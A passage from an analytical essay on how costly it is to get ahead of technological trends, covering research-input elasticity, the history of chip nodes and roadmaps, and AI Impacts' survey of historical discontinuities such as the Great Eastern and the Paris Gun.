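Nobody knows which row is right. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how far AI could speed up research, uses a λ of 0.75, which it takes from Bloom and colleagues, who also assumed it. The appendix of *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of the effect of research input, ranging from 0.10 to 0.85. Doing the research in half the time would cost 13% more at the top of that range and 512 times as much at the bottom.

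Such estimates varied so much that the size of the effect was hard to judge, so Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined many of them in a meta-analysis, *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*. A survey of the field, *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), describes their result as fairly strong diminishing returns to research input. This suggests that λ is well below 1, which makes the top row of the table unlikely.

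Steady growth is a large part of the difficulty. The model in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is Nintil's equation with λ added. The growth rate of technology is proportional to S^λ/A^β, where β, like Nintil's h, measures how quickly progress gets harder. If the number of researchers grows at a constant rate g, technology eventually grows at

λ·g/β

λ and β affect the rate of technological growth only through their ratio. With researchers growing by 4% a year, a λ of 1 and a β of 3.1 give technological growth of 1.29% a year, and a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 give 1.25%. No one could tell these rates apart in real data. Yet doing the same research in half the time costs nothing extra under the first pair of values and 26% more under the second. To tell which pair is right, an economist would need sudden changes in research effort, just as one needs sudden changes in production to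 distinguish Wright's law from Moore's.

Some of the lowest estimates are probably too low. Several come from equations that relate a firm's patents to its research spending, and patent counts are a poor measure of ideas. If a firm doubles its research and makes one excellent invention instead of one ordinary one, it may file no more patents than before. Random errors in the spending figures also push these estimates towards zero. *Estimating Idea Production* warns of many difficulties in choosing measures of research inputs and outputs.

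Data on single firms can also make λ look too high. If two firms race to the same invention, each may appear to get a good return on its spending, though the field has paid for the invention twice. All of these estimates come from research budgets within the ordinary range. No one has observed what happens to a mature field when its number of researchers suddenly rises sixteenfold, so the bottom row of the table is an extrapolation from much smaller changes.

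The formula itself may fail that far out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a version in which technology grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers. In a field with 1,000 researchers, doubling the pace would then take a million, since the logarithm of a million is twice that of a thousand. S^λ also has no upper limit, so it allows any speed if S is large enough. In Scherer's model, however, a project takes at least one period, and a field in which each experiment takes two years must have a similar minimum.

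Higher wages would add to the cost. To double a field's staff within a year or two, the sponsor has to attract trained people from elsewhere, probably by offering more than they now earn. It may also have to raise the pay of those already in the field. The calculations above are in numbers of researchers, so they don't include these raises.

### The price of a five-year lead

These estimates give some support to the claim that large departures from a trend are expensive, provided "large" is measured relative to the normal length of the work. If the elasticity is between 1 and 2, the cost of finishing five years early is as follows.

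| Normal duration | Faster duration | Total cost | Spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 15 years | 1.3 to 1.8 times | 1.8 to 2.4 times |
| 10 years | 5 years | 2 to 4 times | 4 to 8 times |
| 6 years | 1 year | 6 to 36 times | 36 to 216 times |

A sponsor who begins 20 years before the normal date can finish five years early for less than twice the usual cost. A sponsor who begins six years before it would have only one year to do the work if they wanted to finish equally early. That would cost many times as much and would probably fail, because some step is likely to take longer than a year however many people work on it. The last row is far outside the range the studies measured.

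Avoidable delay in ordinary projects makes the first part of a lead cheaper. If two years of a normal ten-year project are avoidable delay, a well-run project could finish in eight years at no extra cost. Finishing in five years would then mean cutting only three more. At the same elasticities, that would cost 1.6 to 2.6 times as much as the eight-year plan, instead of two to four times. If Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida are right about how common such delay is, a sponsor can gain a year or two on a long project through better management alone.

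Even a fourfold increase in cost may not deter a funder if the project is small. A government could easily afford to quadruple spending on a $50 million project, but could hardly do the same for a field that already spends $50 billion a year. The same cost curve could therefore make leads rare in large, mature industries but achievable in small ones.

Crowding would also help keep a trend smooth when budgets fluctuate. If λ is 0.5, an industry that raises its research staff by 50% progresses only 22% faster, and if λ is 0.25, only 11% faster. Booms and slumps in spending would then barely show in the technology's trend. This may be one reason chip progress appeared to follow the calendar more closely than it followed investment. A fixed two-year cycle of design and testing would produce a similar trend, but hiring more researchers would not shorten that cycle, whereas a rich enough sponsor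 could still speed up progress by hiring if the cause were a low λ.

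## Why chip progress kept to a timetable

Until the mid-1990s, chip makers introduced a new generation of manufacturing technology about every three years. For nearly twenty years after that, they did so about every two years. Physics, cost and the need to coordinate many firms all limited the pace, but the change suggests that the pace was also partly a matter of choice. This matters to a sponsor, who could do little to speed up chip progress if a fixed cycle of design and testing set its pace.

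According to *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021), the smallest feature a factory could reliably make shrank by about 30% with each new generation of manufacturing technology, which the industry calls a node. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, each component then took up about half the area, and about twice as many fit on the same piece of silicon.

### How factories make transistors smaller

Chip makers print circuits with light. A machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Chemicals remove part of the coating and etch the pattern into the layer below. The factory repeats this for each layer of the chip.

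The finest pattern that a single exposure can print depends on the wavelength of the light:

half-pitch = k × λ/NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense pattern. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the rest of the process and can't go below 0.25. For a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), an NA of 1.35 and a k of 0.28, the half-pitch is 40 nanometres.

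Better masks and coatings lower k a little at a time. Moving to a shorter wavelength is a much bigger change, because it needs a new light source, new optics and new coatings that all work together. This is one reason lithography advanced in steps.

Chipmakers chose the size of each step partly for convenience. Shrinking features by 5% at a time would have taken seven steps to halve a component's area, and designers would have had to adapt their chips at each step. Larger steps require fewer redesigns for the same gain, but more new techniques have to succeed at once.

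Engineers were often wrong about how small they could make the features on a chip. In a talk to chip designers in 2003, Moore recalled thinking that one micron, or 1,000 nanometres, was probably the limit, and later that a quarter of a micron was. By then, factories were printing 50-nanometre lines with 193-nanometre light, which he said he would once have thought impossible.

Getting past each limit depended on particular inventions. For example, the insulating layer inside a transistor had become so thin, only a couple of nanometres, that current leaked through it. Moore showed an experimental material that allowed a thicker layer, worked better electrically and cut the leakage a hundredfold. A rich sponsor could have paid for a wider search for such materials, but could not have known when it would succeed.

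### Why clock speed stopped rising

Clock speed met a limit that money could barely move. The power that a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed in 1974 that if all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltage shrink by 30%, it can switch about 43% faster while the chip produces no more heat per square millimetre. For decades, smaller transistors were also faster at no extra cost in heat.

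This worked only as long as the voltage kept falling. Processors had gone from 12 volts to 5 and then lower, but at very low voltages transistors leak current even when they are off. Moore suspected in 2003 that the limit was around one volt.

| Change at a new node | Power per transistor | Heat per square millimetre |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage falls 30%, clock runs 43% faster | 0.49 times | Same |
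| Voltage stays, clock runs 43% faster | Same | 2 times |
| Voltage and clock speed both stay | 0.7 times | 1.4 times |

Clock speeds levelled off in 2003 and 2004. Density kept rising, because a factory can fit more transistors on a chip without making them switch faster. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip, but these help only if programmers can divide up the work. If a tenth of a program must run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Flamm found that the performance of Intel's desktop processors rose by 58% a year from 1995 to 2000 and by 17% a year from 2005 to 2016 on one set of standard tests of everyday computing.

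The last row of the table shows that heat remained a problem even at a constant clock speed. Some researchers expected that by 2018 up to half of a chip's cores would have to stay off at any time to keep it from overheating.

Expensive cooling gave a small lead in clock speed. In 2012 IBM sold a mainframe processor that ran at 5.5 gigahertz, while Intel's fastest ran at 4. The 38% difference equals about two years of progress at the rate Dennard's rule allowed with a new node every two years. IBM's next processors ran more slowly. A sponsor would have needed a different kind of switch to get ten years ahead.

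### The cost of a factory and the demand for a new node

Making transistors smaller also required ever more expensive factories. Moore discussed the cost with Gibbs in *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview. People had once worried that only a couple of companies could afford a billion-dollar factory, but by then Intel had one that cost $2.7 billion. Moore called the sums absurd but saw no shortage of capital. In 2024 TSMC put the cost of three factories in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each.

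A factory has to earn back its cost, and it earns most while its chips are among the most advanced. Suppose a $2.7 billion factory stays at the leading edge only until the next node arrives. Each year at the leading edge then costs $900 million if nodes arrive every three years, and $1.35 billion if they arrive every two. The real difference is smaller, because a factory can keep making older chips and its owner can upgrade it. Industry planners assumed that an owner would upgrade a factory at most twice.

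For a long time, factories offset much of the rise in processing cost per square centimetre at each node by occasionally moving to larger wafers, which spread the cost over more silicon. In 2005 Intel expected the next move, to 450-millimetre wafers, at the 22-nanometre node. It reached that node in 2012 without them, and the industry was still using the old size in 2020.

A new node is also worth little to a manufacturer if its customers can't use it. Flamm cites estimates that designing an advanced chip cost less than $30 million in 2004, $170 million in 2010 and $270 million in 2014. To recover $270 million, a customer who expects to sell a million chips would have to add $270 to the price of each one, compared with $2.70 for a customer who expects to sell 100 million.

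Even large customers sometimes declined to move to a new node. Nvidia and AMD, which design graphics chips and pay other firms to make them, started using the 28-nanometre node in 2011. Many chip designers complained that transistors cost more at the next node, and Nvidia and AMD skipped it, staying at 28 nanometres until 2016. Manufacturers therefore got no graphics-chip orders from either company for the skipped node, although it was ready on time. It would probably have been even less attractive two years earlier.

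### How roadmaps set the dates

Chip makers buy most of their machines and materials from other firms. A change to one manufacturing step usually requires changes to the steps before and after it, and the firms have to plan these changes long before the chips exist. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* explains that these firms depend on one another but can't fully see what the others are doing. A common target lets them all prepare for the same date.

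From the 1970s, memory chips provided an informal target because a new generation arrived every three years and held four times as much as the last. Moore told Gibbs that the industry had seemed to move more or less at random before Japanese manufacturers noticed this pattern. Once those manufacturers could see where the industry was going, they became very strong competitors.

American firms turned the target into a formal plan in the 1990s (Flamm 2004, *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*). Much of this work took place at SEMATECH, a research consortium that American chip makers had founded in 1987 to catch up with Japan. It had a budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. In the first national roadmap, published in 1992, chip makers and their suppliers worked out which technologies the next nodes would need and when each had to be ready.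 They also identified "showstoppers", problems that could delay the whole schedule unless more research was done.

Coordination saved money because a machine that is finished early can't be used until everything else is ready. Suppose a node needs ten new technologies, and nine of them will take three years. A firm that spends twice as much to finish the tenth in two years gains nothing until the other nine are ready. The node can arrive a year early only if all ten technologies do.

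A chip maker that wanted to be several years early would therefore have had to pay for much of its suppliers' research as well as its own, and at first it would have been their only customer for the new equipment. Moore said that each firm did try to get ahead of the curve. But a lead of a few months is much cheaper than one of several years, because the firm can use equipment its suppliers are already developing for everyone.

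Falling behind was expensive too. According to figures Intel published in 2015, the cost of making a transistor fell by about 30% at each node. A competitor one node behind would have paid over 40% more per transistor, in an industry where companies usually responded to any problem by cutting prices.

### A self-fulfilling prophecy

The best-known explanation for Moore's law, that it came true because people believed it, depends on these penalties. Moore told Gibbs that "it has become a self-fulfilling prophecy" because "people know they have to stay on that curve to remain competitive."

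Flamm similarly argued in 2004 that firms kept to the timetable because they expected their competitors to, even if a slower schedule would have been more profitable for all of them. He thought nothing in physics made Moore's law inevitable. The Technium gives a blunter account from Andrew Odlyzko, who worked at Bell Laboratories. He said managers told a brilliant researcher and 999 colleagues to double the performance of the company's processors in 18 months or be fired, rather than asking the researcher to leapfrog the competition.

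The Technium objects that a shared target can't explain why anyone was able to reach it. Investors would also have welcomed batteries that doubled in performance every two years, but believing in them did not produce them. Some trends also began before anyone had described them. The density of magnetic storage began rising exponentially in 1956, nine years before Moore's article, so early engineers could not have been trying to follow a published curve.

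The cost of solar panels has fallen by about 10% a year for decades, so the essay is wrong to claim that they have not become cheaper exponentially. The example still shows that people can't simply choose how fast costs fall, because solar manufacturers would have liked to cut them by 30% a year and did not.

The objection is strong against the claim that belief alone was enough, but few people who used the phrase meant that. Physics left a lot of room to shrink transistors, and a shared schedule helped firms shrink them at the same pace. Without that schedule, progress would have been much the same if it depended mostly on the technology, but slower and less regular if it depended mostly on coordination.

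The industry's record against its own roadmaps fits neither explanation perfectly. The 1994 roadmap kept nodes three years apart, but the next node arrived a year early. The 1999 edition planned a return to three-year gaps, but firms again took two years. Firms were evidently doing more than following a published plan, and competition probably mattered more than the plan's exact dates.

### From three years to two

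The shorter cycle is the best evidence that people had some control over the pace. It had several causes. In 1992 SEMATECH made it a goal to shorten the time between nodes, and the roadmaps gave suppliers a reason to believe that chip makers would want new equipment sooner. Korean firms had become major competitors, and Taiwanese firms were growing fast. In a passage that The Technium quotes, Moore wrote "We changed the slope," explaining that once the industry recognised it was on a three-year cycle, firms moved to two years to get slightly ahead of the competition.

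Intel first adopted the faster pace to catch up. It had left the memory business in 1985, and by 1991 its manufacturing was three years behind the memory makers'. It then adopted a new node every two years while they still took three, and caught up in 1997. Catching up was comparatively easy because a firm that is behind can buy equipment that others have already tested. After 1997, Intel had to keep the same pace with equipment that was new to everyone.

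Intel also shortened the time between developing a process and mass-producing chips with it. Under a policy it called "copy exactly", each new factory reproduced one that already worked. Moore told Fortune (2002) that this shortened the life of a product generation by a couple of years.

The faster pace also coincided with much higher spending. Intel's research budget rose from about $1.9 billion in 1996 to $2.5 billion in 1997, and research effort across the industry had been growing for decades. Nobody can say how much of the faster pace came from the spending and how much from better coordination. Flamm doubts that the effect of the roadmaps can even be separated from the effect of announcing them, since suppliers who expect a faster cycle will work to it.

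Measured in nodes, the industry was seven years ahead of its old trend by 2014. Memory makers were using the 350-nanometre node in 1994, and Intel reached 14 nanometres, nine nodes later, in 2014. At the old pace of one node every three years, this would have taken 27 years instead of 20. The lead grew by about four months a year.

The lead looks smaller when measured by transistor density. In figures Intel published in 2015, the average area per transistor fell by only 38% at each node from 2002 to 2012, partly because the wiring between transistors had become more complex. At that rate density doubles every 2.9 years, only slightly faster than the old schedule of every three years. Flamm finds it suspicious that the fall was exactly the same at five nodes in a row, and thinks Intel may have reported a long-run trend instead of measured averages.

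Costs followed a similar pattern. If processing a square centimetre of silicon always costs the same, halving the area of a transistor every three years lowers its cost by 21% a year, and halving it every two years lowers it by 29%. Intel's cost per transistor fell by only about 16% a year from 2002 to 2012, because processing had become more expensive and the larger wafers that might have offset this never came. The industry kept to its timetable partly by accepting a smaller gain at each step.

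The price evidence for the change is mixed. The table uses price indices that Flamm compiled for DRAM, the main type of computer memory. The last four rows come from Korean export prices.

| Period | Usual time between nodes | Yearly change in DRAM prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1980 | 3 years | −46% |
| 1980–1985 | 3 years | −43% |
| 1985–1990 | 3 years | −25% |
| 1990–1995 | 3 years | −17% |
| 1995–1999 | 2 years | −44% |
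| 1999–2005 | 2 years | −29% |
| 2005–2011 | 2 years | −38% |
| 2011–2016 | 2 years, then longer | +2% |

Prices fell much faster in the late 1990s than in the ten years before. But trade disputes had kept prices high in those ten years, and prices had fallen just as fast in the 1970s, when new nodes came every three years. On average, prices fell about 34% a year from 1974 to 1995 and about 37% a year from 1995 to 2011.

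Flamm had predicted something like this in 2004. He calculated that the shorter cycle should speed up the long-run fall in prices from 30% to about 41% a year. By the indices he used at the time, memory and processor prices had fallen by more than 60% a year in the late 1990s. Measured in logarithms, the shorter cycle explained only about three tenths of that acceleration. He attributed the rest to temporary causes, such as swings in demand and stronger competition, and expected them to fade.

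### Intel's 10-nanometre process

Intel's two-year cycle broke down after 2014, when the company tried to take a larger step than usual. It planned to follow its 14-nanometre process with a 10-nanometre one in 2016. (By then, such names no longer gave the size of any part of a transistor.) Intel aimed to multiply the density by 2.7, from about 37 million transistors per square millimetre to about 101 million, rather than double it as usual.

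If density doubles every two years, a 2.7-fold gain equals 2.9 years of progress. If Intel had achieved that gain in two years, it would have been about ten months ahead of the trend. Nodes were starting to take longer, and Intel presented the bigger gain at each one as a way to make up for the extra time, not as a bid for a large lead. In 2015 Intel moved the date to late 2017, which would have put it almost exactly on the old trend.

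The new process needed wires 36 nanometres apart, and Intel had to print them with 193-nanometre light. A single exposure can print lines no closer than about 80 nanometres apart. Manufacturers get finer patterns by depositing material along the sides of each printed line and then removing the line, which leaves two lines where there was one. Doing this once gives a spacing of 40 nanometres, which was still too wide, so Intel had to do it twice. Each repetition adds several steps, and a small error in any of them can ruin the chip.

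At the same time, Intel began using cobalt instead of copper for the finest wires, and it saved space by connecting each transistor's gate from directly above the transistor instead of from one side.

Combining so many changes is risky even if each one is reasonable. Suppose a process needs five new techniques, and each has an independent 80% chance of working on schedule. The chance that all five do is only 33%, compared with 64% if the process needed two.

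Intel shipped a few 10-nanometre processors in 2018 but did not sell them in large numbers until the second half of 2019. The move to 10 nanometres took about five years and delivered as much progress as the old trend would have in 2.9 years, leaving Intel about two years behind that trend.

In April 2018 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that the share of working chips was improving more slowly than expected. He blamed the high density target and the number of times the factory had to pattern some layers. His successor, Bob Swan, said in 2019 that Intel had set a more aggressive goal just as progress was getting harder. He promised that the next process would go back to doubling density.

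TSMC took smaller steps, and its experience supports this explanation. Its 10-nanometre process went into production for Apple by early 2017, and many in the industry saw it as only half a node beyond Intel's 14-nanometre process. TSMC's 7-nanometre process followed in 2018 and was nearly as dense as Intel's 10-nanometre process. The finest wires in TSMC's 7-nanometre process were 40 nanometres apart, so the company had to double the lines only once.

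But the size of the step can't have been Intel's only problem. The next process had the more modest target and was also late, and chips made with it went on sale only at the end of 2023. Intel may have managed its development badly. The case is therefore weak evidence that no firm could have made the larger step on time, though it is good evidence that a firm can lose years by trying to do too much at once.

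### The wait for extreme ultraviolet light

Light with a much shorter wavelength would have spared Intel most of the repeated patterning. The industry had long been working on it. In his 2003 talk, Moore described a prototype that used extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of about 13 nanometres, and could already print 50-nanometre lines. He expected a difficult transition. Nearly everything absorbs this light, including glass and air, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The prototype's mirrors had 88 layers and had to be shaped considerably more accurately than the Hubble telescope's mirror.

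Samsung and TSMC began mass-producing chips with extreme ultraviolet light in 2018 and 2019, about fifteen years after the talk. The light source caused much of the delay. Each mirror reflects about 70% of the light, so only 2% is left after eleven reflections. A factory machine needs a source of about 250 watts to expose 125 wafers an hour. Early sources produced around 10 watts, enough for perhaps five wafers an hour.

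The largest chip makers all wanted the machines, so lack of interest didn't cause the delay. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to put nearly €1.4 billion into research at ASML, the Dutch company developing them. The money may have sped up the work, but the machines still took another six years. Intel's trouble with its 10-nanometre process could have been one company's mistake, but problems with the light source delayed every company. They are therefore better evidence of a physical limit that even a rich sponsor would have struggled to overcome quickly.

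The delay also shows how a trend can stay smooth when an important part of the plan fails. Chip makers put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines with the existing light source, and then patterned the same layer several times. These methods were expensive, but they kept density rising for more than a decade. A project with only one route to its goal has no such alternative if that route fails.

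### Density and cost in 2025 and 2026

Density is still rising, but much more slowly. TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in volume at the end of 2025. It claims a typical chip is about 15% denser than one made with the improved 3-nanometre process it had introduced two years earlier. At the old rate of doubling every two years, a 15% gain would have taken about five months. TSMC promised a further 7% to 10% from its next process, scheduled for the second half of 2026.

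Memory built into processors has done worse. TSMC's standard memory cell was no smaller in the improved 3-nanometre process than in the 5-nanometre one before it. This memory takes up a large part of many chips, so it limits their overall density even when other transistors shrink.

Cost per transistor may have stopped falling long before density slowed this much. Asterisk reports estimates by the consulting firm International Business Strategies that the cost was lowest at the 28-nanometre node in 2011, and had returned to about its 2005 level at the 3-nanometre node. But Intel's figures show it still falling by 22% a year between 2012 and 2014. The estimates may include the cost of designing a chip and making its masks, while Intel's figures cover only manufacturing. Flamm warns that charts of this kind rarely include their assumptions.

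TSMC does not publish its prices, but trade press reports put a 2-nanometre wafer at about $30,000 and a 3-nanometre one at about $20,000. If the reports are right and the new wafer holds 15% more transistors, each transistor costs the customer about 30% more. Buyers of the newest chips are now paying for speed and lower power use. A sponsor who wanted still denser chips ahead of schedule could no longer count on cheaper transistors to repay part of the cost.

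## Technologies that jumped ahead of their trend

The chip industry took twenty years to get seven years ahead of its old timetable. A few technologies have gone much further in a single step. In 1858 British shipbuilders launched a ship about six times as large as any other afloat. In 1945 American scientists exploded a bomb that released over two thousand times as much energy for its weight as any earlier explosive. Cases like these are the most direct evidence of what it takes to get far ahead of a trend.

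### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped ahead of their trend. It offered readers a bounty for suggestions, asked questions on Facebook and Quora, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. It set many suggestions aside because it couldn't find a measure with usable historical data. It ended up with 21 case studies covering 38 trends, from the length of bridges to deaths from syphilis.

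At each new record, a researcher judged whether progress so far looked linear or exponential and when the current trend had begun. The old rate was the average rate of progress between the first and latest points of that trend.

The largest ships of Britain's Royal Navy grew from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 tons in 1855, or about 0.43% a year. In 1858, the Great Eastern measured 22,990 tons, 5.97 times the 1855 figure. At the old rate, that increase would have taken 419 years. It took three, so the ship was 416 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* uses navy ships to represent all ships because there was no long record of civilian ones. This is reasonable, since the largest ship in the world in 1855 was only slightly larger than the navy's largest.

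Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one discontinuity, meaning a jump of ten years or more ahead of the trend, and 15 had one of over a century. AI Impacts counted 88 discontinuities but judged only 20 of them robust. Records of book production, for instance, have one point every fifty or a hundred years, so a point a century ahead of the curve is not very surprising.

Ten events were robust jumps of more than a century ahead of trend. On average, such jumps accounted for about 14% of a trend's total progress, but they made up only 1.4% of new data points. Grace, one of the survey's main researchers, concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

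AI Impacts measured some of the ten events in the table against a linear trend and others against an exponential one. The last column uses the same records but assumes an exponential trend for all ten.

| Event | Change in the record | Lead in the survey (years) | Lead over a constant-percentage trend (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure, 13 to 63 metres | 8,510 | 8,510 |
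| Great Eastern, 1858 | Largest ship, 3,853 to 22,990 tons | 416 | 416 |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message, 14 to 455 knots | 2,085 | 203 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message, 455 to 35,381 knots | 1,335 | 12 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude, 17 to 42 kilometres | 227 | 60 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing, 26 to 106 knots | 351 | 101 |
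| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span, 1,850 to 3,501 feet | 132 | 54 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power relative to TNT, 1.9 to 4,500 | 6,800 | 6,800 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic, 288 to 10,000 knots | about 500 | 28 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor, 35 to 93 kelvin | 140 | 34 |

In the last column, five of the ten leads are under a century, though all are above ten years. The R-7 shows why the choice between linear and exponential growth matters so much. The top speed for carrying a weapon across the Atlantic had risen from 138 knots in 1937 to 288 in 1945. Reaching 10,000 knots would have taken over 500 years if speed kept rising by 18 knots a year, but 40 if it kept doubling every eight years. A handful of records over eight years is too little data to tell which description is better.

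Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, had the same difficulty with round-the-world travel times. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, he estimates that the first plane to take the overall record, in 1931, was 11 years ahead of the trend if one plots the time itself and about 40 years ahead if one plots its logarithm. Leads of several centuries therefore depend partly on the choice of curve, and are not a good guide to how hard the advance was.

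### How common jumps are in technology generally

In the survey, 32% of trends had a large, robust jump. The share for technology in general should be lower, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain one. If 5% of all trends contained such a jump, and people were ten times as likely to suggest a trend that did, about 34% of the suggested trends would contain one, close to the survey's 32%.

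The 32% is only a loose upper bound because some errors would make it too low. AI Impacts studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. When early data were sparse, it could not call a jump robust even if one had occurred.

Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in a later survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big. He then assumed that a third of those would prove large and robust by AI Impacts' standard if examined more closely, which gives four of the 50 technologies, or 8%.

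A commenter from AI Impacts checked this assumption against the group's own work. AI Impacts had studied seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had plausibly made a big jump, and had found large, robust jumps in three. A third is therefore a reasonable guess, though seven is a small sample. The commenter also pointed out that broad entries, such as robotics, are more likely to contain a jump somewhere than narrow ones, such as condoms. But when Sempere divided his list by breadth, 24% of each group had a big jump.

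He measured nothing, though, and he admits that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them. But he thinks AI Impacts' standard is too strict, because it excludes jumps with poor data, such as the fall in book prices after printing reached Europe. AI Impacts left that case out partly because book prices seem to have dropped about as much when paper replaced parchment.

Another commenter objected that almost any development can be made to look continuous with enough hindsight and enough measures, so it would be better to ask whether its effects were sudden for people outside the field. European ships, for example, may have grown gradually and still shocked the Japanese. That is a good question about a technology's consequences, but it is less useful for estimating cost, because an advance can surprise outsiders without being ahead of its trend.

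### Single features and overall performance

The survey's most relevant finding for cost is that features of products had 4.6 discontinuities per trend, while measures of performance had 0.3. The features had 32 leads of over a century, and the measures of performance had none. Competition for easy gains could explain this difference, but so could tradeoffs. An engineer can improve one feature by sacrificing others, but can't improve a product overall that way. If tradeoffs are the explanation, a large lead on a single feature could be fairly cheap, and a large lead in overall performance very expensive.

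The averages are weaker evidence for this than they look. All 73 discontinuities in product features come from five subjects: ship size, the height of structures, speed across the Atlantic, bridge spans and altitude. Only six trends measure performance, and they contain two discontinuities. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, and the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet that beat the airspeed record by 310 miles an hour in 1956, was 19 years ahead.

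Even the absence of large jumps in performance depends on excluding two earlier cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, which each look more than a thousand years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts left them out because it may not know about the machines that came before them. If they counted, the performance trends would average 0.7 discontinuities each, and two of the four would be large.

How the trends are classified matters even more. The survey's totals imply that AI Impacts classed airspeed as a measure of performance but the speed of crossing the Atlantic as a feature. Yet speed is the main reason to send a telegram. Moving the three Atlantic trends to the performance group would raise its average to 2.0, with eight large jumps among nine trends. The remaining features would average 4.4, so the gap between the groups would shrink from more than tenfold to about twofold.

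Grace adds that features may be over-represented because they are easy to measure, which makes them easier to choose and makes jumps in them easier to find. The individual cases are therefore a better test of whether people got ahead by sacrificing something else.

### The Great Eastern

Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the leading British engineer of his day, designed the Great Eastern to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. Iron made such a ship possible. The longest wooden warships of the time measured about 335 feet, and their seams were opening under the strain. The Great Eastern was 692 feet long and had a double iron hull.

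The ship was a commercial failure. Its first voyage to America brought in $120,000 instead of the expected $700,000, with overheads of $72,000 and interest of $5,000 a day. There was never enough demand for the route to Australia, and apparently nobody ever filled the cargo holds. When the ship hit a rock, it was too big to repair by the usual methods. The owners eventually sold it, and the new owners used it to lay telegraph cable.

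The shipbuilders already had a material that allowed much larger ships, but other builders held back because a ship of that size could not make a profit. AI Impacts attributes the jump to some combination of technical innovation and poor financial decisions. This fits the idea that firms could often go faster but see no profit in it, and that a sponsor willing to lose money can get ahead on a measure the market does not reward.

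The Great Eastern's lead was large, but probably much smaller than 416 years. Navy ships had been increasing in size at an accelerating rate, and their tonnage fits a curve that reaches infinity in about 1869. On that curve the Great Eastern was 11 years ahead, the maximum possible for a ship launched in 1858. Real ships didn't follow the curve for much longer, so it understates the lead.

Brunel's Great Eastern was about four decades ahead of other ships in size, judging by how long they took to catch up. No ship was longer until 1899, and none had a larger gross tonnage until 1901. The City of Paris, a liner completed in 1889, had only 56% of the Great Eastern's gross tonnage, according to figures in The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size*. The Great Eastern's lead would be much smaller on any measure that included profit.

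### The Paris Gun

In 1918 the German army shelled Paris from 75 miles away with a gun that could send a shell 42 kilometres into the air. The previous altitude record in the survey's data was about 17 kilometres, reached in 1914, and the gun's 227-year lead over the trend is based on that figure. Grace gives the previous record as about one mile, but this must be a mistake, because balloons had gone higher more than a century before the gun.

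The gun was a poor weapon in most other respects. Its shells carried little explosive, its barrel needed frequent replacement, and it couldn't reliably hit anything smaller than a city. The army could accept these drawbacks because it apparently wanted to frighten the people of Paris more than to destroy the city.

If a gun gives every shell the same energy, and one ignores air resistance, the height a shell reaches is inversely proportional to its weight. A shell 40% as heavy would go 2.5 times as high, which matches the jump from 17 to 42 kilometres. But the Paris Gun was also the largest gun of the war, so its small payload may not explain the whole jump.

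Grace suggests that armies could have built such a gun for some time but had not found it worthwhile. She offers this only as a possible explanation and says she has little idea why the gun shot so much higher than earlier ones. If she is right, the altitude record before 1918 mostly reflected what armies wanted from their guns, and a project that wanted altitude for its own sake could have reached it sooner, though without producing a better gun.

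### Thresholds that forced a jump

Four of the ten events involve crossing the Atlantic. In each case, the technology had been improving for years but was no use for the crossing until it could cover the whole distance. For example, a telegraph cable that stops in the middle of the ocean is useless, however fast it carries signals.

Before 1858, the fastest message from New York to London went by ship and took over a week. The first Atlantic cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. The cable worked for only about a month, and a ship would have delivered any text longer than about 1,400 words sooner. Its lead of 2,085 years over the trend therefore applies only to the speed of short messages. Engineers did not lay another working cable until 1866, mostly because too few people would support the project.

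Aeroplanes show the threshold more clearly. In 1903 the Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed ocean liners did not average until 1909. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. But planes could not fly that far until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The record for Atlantic crossing speed therefore jumped, even though planes had been getting faster fairly steadily for sixteen years.

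For missiles, physics made the jump unavoidable. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so how far it goes depends on how fast it is moving when its engines stop. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the earth, a missile launched at the best angle crosses a distance R at an average speed of

√(gR/2)

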